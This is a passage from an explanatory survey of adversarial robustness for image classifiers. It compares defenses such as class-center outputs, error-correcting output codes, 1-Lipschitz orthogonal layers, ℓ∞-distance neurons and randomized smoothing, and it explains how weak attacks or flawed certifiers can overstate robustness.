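A new output layer could still help a network that also trains on adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues compared their centers with a softmax on the same network, ResNet-32, under adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show accuracy under untargeted 50-step PGD:

| Attack used in training | Output | Clean accuracy | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
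| Targeted | Softmax | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Targeted | Centers | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted | Softmax | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted | Centers | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

The centers seem to add 1 to 6 points of accuracy at the usual budget and up to 29 at the larger one. But in the second row, doubling the budget lowers accuracy by only 8 points, compared with 32 for the softmax network trained in the same way. Such a small drop suggests that the attack is failing.

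Croce and Hein tested the network with centers, which had a reported accuracy of 55.0% under attack. Its accuracy was 57.07% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 43.48% under the full AutoAttack. They didn't test the matching softmax network, so its true accuracy is unknown. In the same evaluation, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of other networks with plain adversarial training by about 3 to 5 points. A drop of that size would leave the softmax network at 49% or more. By this rough estimate, the centers made adversarial training less effective, perhaps because the attack used in training was also weaker against the new output.

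Mustafa and colleagues reported that adding adversarial training to their loss raised accuracy under PGD from 27.2% to 46.7% and clean accuracy from 90.5% to 91.9%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the adversarial examples in training were probably too weak to teach the network much. The 0.28% that Croce and Hein measured may come from a version without adversarial training, so we can't tell from it how robust the combination is.

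The largest claim of this kind is for error-correcting output codes. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) trains all the bit classifiers together and encourages them to differ. It reports up to 17.4 points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's method. When the code is combined with adversarial training, it reports about 18 points more than adversarial training alone. The gain over Verma and Swami means little, because their method scored below 5% under a suitable attack. The gain over adversarial training would be remarkable, since it exceeds the 13.6 points associated with synthetic training images on RobustBench, but nobody seems to have tested it independently with an attack designed for the code.

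*Contrastive ECOC* (2025) learns the codewords of an output code instead of fixing them in advance. Better codewords can correct more wrong bits, up to the limit of 28% of bits for ten classes, but they don't by themselves reduce how many bits an attacker can flip. A convincing test would attack the raw outputs of all the bit classifiers together, target every wrong codeword, and compare the results with those of an adversarially trained softmax network of the same size.

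## Layers with a proven bound on sensitivity

Keeping the class centers apart failed to stop attacks because nothing limited how far a small change in the pixels could move a network's features. Another family of modules sets that limit by bounding how much each layer can amplify a change. Designers can then prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change a given prediction.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under any perturbation within the budget. As *LiST* (2026) points out, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack can't inflate it.

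### Lipschitz constants

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

So the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. L depends on the norm. For the two-feature classifier in the first section, s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.3, L is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, in the ℓ2 norm and 2 + 3 = 5 in the ℓ∞ norm. The input (0.60, 0.40) scored 0.30, so an ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of at least 0.30/5 = 0.06 to bring the score to zero.

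Constants multiply across layers. If the first layer stretches a change by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch it by at most L₁L₂. For K layers,

$$L \le L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_K$$

Multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a bound too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024. The true constant can be much smaller than this product. Suppose one layer doubles the first feature and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both features unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. Designers therefore try to give every layer a constant of exactly 1 and to avoid shrinking features.

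Standard self-attention doesn't fit this scheme because it has no finite Lipschitz constant, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. They know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The constraint therefore rules out the transformer architecture used by RobustBench's top ImageNet models.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the map from image to logits is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, and the predicted class leads the runner-up by a margin M. To change the prediction, an attacker must lower the leading logit by some amount a and raise another by b, with a + b at least M. This moves the logits by a distance of at least √(a² + b²), which is smallest when a and b are both M/2. The logits can't move farther than the image does, so

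$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \sqrt{\Big(\frac{M}{2}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{M}{2}\Big)^2} = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A margin of 0.5 therefore guarantees that the label stays the same within a radius of about 0.35. The usual ℓ2 test radii for certified networks on CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, so this image is certified at the first two but not the third. If the network is instead 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, each logit can change by up to the largest pixel change, and the radius is M/2.

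Computing this certificate takes one ordinary run of the network. But a large margin doesn't show that a network is robust unless its Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

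A network with a tiny margin on every image certifies almost nothing, so training has to enlarge the margins. A common method subtracts an offset, typically √2 times the target radius, from the correct logit before computing the cross-entropy loss. The loss is then low only if the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least that offset.

### Orthogonal layers and convolutions

The ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a linear layer Wx + b is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Dividing W by this value sets the constant to 1 but can leave the other singular values well below 1. A feature that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per layer keeps only 4% of its size after 30 layers, and the margin shrinks with it. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1, so it rotates or reflects the features without changing any distances.

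Training usually breaks orthogonality, since an ordinary gradient step changes each weight separately. One solution is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and compute the weights from it:

$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^{\top})$$

This matrix exponential is always orthogonal. With two features, it is simply a rotation, and training chooses the angle.

Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal because each pixel contributes to several overlapping outputs. Several designs use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the image edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. Making each of these matrices orthogonal makes the whole convolution orthogonal, but every layer must then compute a transform and its inverse.

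Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid convolutions in *LipNeXt*. They prove that a single-channel convolution of this kind preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Their network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

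### Why ReLU wastes the margin

ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope is zero for negative inputs, so it discards part of the signal. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that this limits what a network can represent. Suppose a network has linear layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and an activation function like ReLU, which acts on each value separately and never decreases. If its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear.

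For example, an ordinary network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer's weights, (1, −1), and the second layer's, (1, 1), both have length √2, so the constraint requires dividing each layer's weights by √2. The result is |x|/2, which has half the slope and therefore gives half the margin.

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each one. With groups of two and the larger value first, (3, 5, 2, 1) becomes (5, 3, 2, 1). Sorting reorders the values without shrinking them. In the example, the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2, and GroupSort turns these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Final weights of (1, −1)/√2 then give exactly |x|.

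The problem with ReLU applies to plain stacks of layers. With a shortcut connection, a layer can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that suitable residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

### Neurons for the ℓ∞ norm

An ℓ2 certificate offers little protection against ℓ∞ attacks, because the usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, about four times the largest of the three test radii.

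A linear neuron is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm only if the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1, which makes it behave much like an average. Suppose a neuron should detect whether any of 100 binary inputs is on. With equal weights of 0.01, turning on one input changes the output by 0.01. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved that, for this task with d inputs, there are data on which no network of such neurons and ordinary activation functions, however deep, can certify a radius above 1/(2d). With 100 inputs that limit is 0.005, while other 1-Lipschitz classifiers can certify 0.5.

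An ℓ∞-distance neuron, introduced in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), replaces the weighted sum with a distance:

$$u(x) = \|x - w\|_\infty + b$$

For the input (0.2, 0.7), weights (0.5, 0.1) and b = 0, the absolute differences are 0.3 and 0.6, so the output is the larger of these, 0.6. If an attacker changes each input by at most 0.03, the output stays between 0.57 and 0.63. With suitable weights, the neuron can also output the largest of its inputs, as the detection task requires.

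L-infinity distance neurons are hard to train because the gradient involves only the input with the largest difference. Designers start with a smoother distance and gradually sharpen it, but the smoother version can have a Lipschitz constant in the hundreds. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, changed the training loss to allow for this, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.30% to 40.06%. A later design from the same group, which also uses the smaller differences, reached 40.39%. The sparse gradients could easily make PGD miss adversarial examples too, but the certificate doesn't depend on PGD.

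### Certified accuracy today

Hu and colleagues compared their network with BRONet, the convolutional design from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii:

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
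| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

As with adversarial training, data matters more than the choice of module. Synthetic images added 7.7 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at the smallest radius. With those images, networks of 59 to 83 million parameters scored between 76.4% and 78.3% across seven ways of constraining the layers.

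On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50, a far smaller network, has about 76% clean accuracy. The smaller radius is a very weak guarantee for large photographs, because a change of that size spread evenly over a 224×224 color image alters each pixel value by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

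Adversarially trained networks have much higher accuracy under attack than networks with a proven sensitivity bound can certify. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* reports about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255. The best LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the figures are 40.39% certified and 73.71% under attack for the RobustBench leader.

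These gaps are larger than the difference in true robustness, because they compare a lower bound with an upper bound. For Lipschitz networks that label every pixel, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that the gap between certified and attacked accuracy widens as the budget grows, partly because the bounds are tight only at small budgets.

At 8/255, however, loose bounds can't explain most of the gap for at least one kind of certified network. Interval bound propagation, described in the previous section on equilibrium layers, also works on ordinary networks trained for it. The BRONet paper lists one such network with 35.3% certified accuracy and 35.4% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. It is less robust than Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, unless some attack can lower that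 network's 48.51% by another 13 points. The certified network's clean accuracy is also lower, at 48.9%, compared with 82.52% for the ResNet-18 and about 95% for an ordinary network.

Clean accuracy drops less at the ℓ2 radii, where the best LipNeXt is 2 or 3 points below an ordinary network. But an ℓ2 guarantee doesn't extend to larger ℓ∞ budgets. BRONet's accuracy fell to 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255.

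Progress at that budget has been slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four training methods based on interval bounds and found that the later ones improved only marginally on the first. They also found that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test set. The proof for each test image remains valid, but the reported certified accuracy is too optimistic for new images.

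### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the noise-and-vote method from the section on equilibrium layers, obtains an ℓ2 guarantee without constraining the layers. If the base network predicts the top two classes with probabilities p_A and p_B under normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the winner of the vote can't change within the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

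where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, R is 0.32. The guarantee holds for any base network, but it covers only the averaged classifier. Estimating the probabilities typically takes over 10,000 evaluations per image, according to Gao and colleagues, and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of this sampling with an analytic approximation and reports certification almost ten times as fast.

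### When the certificate is wrong

A proof about a network's equations may not hold for the program that runs them. A common method for estimating a layer's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes the computed Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which flaws in a published certifier led it to certify 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

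LipNeXt saves computation by using low-precision arithmetic and restoring exact orthogonality only once per pass through the training data. Small errors can compound over many layers. If each of 96 matrices had a largest singular value of 1.001 instead of 1, the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant would be 1.10, and the guaranteed radius would be 9% smaller. An evaluator can check for such errors by computing the singular values of the trained weights in high precision.

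Rounding also affects the predictions themselves. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents a certifier that allows for the largest possible rounding error at every input within the budget. This lowers certified accuracy only slightly on the tested models, except those for CIFAR-10. Running PGD inside the certified radius is an additional test that takes little compute. Any adversarial example it finds there proves that the certificate is wrong.
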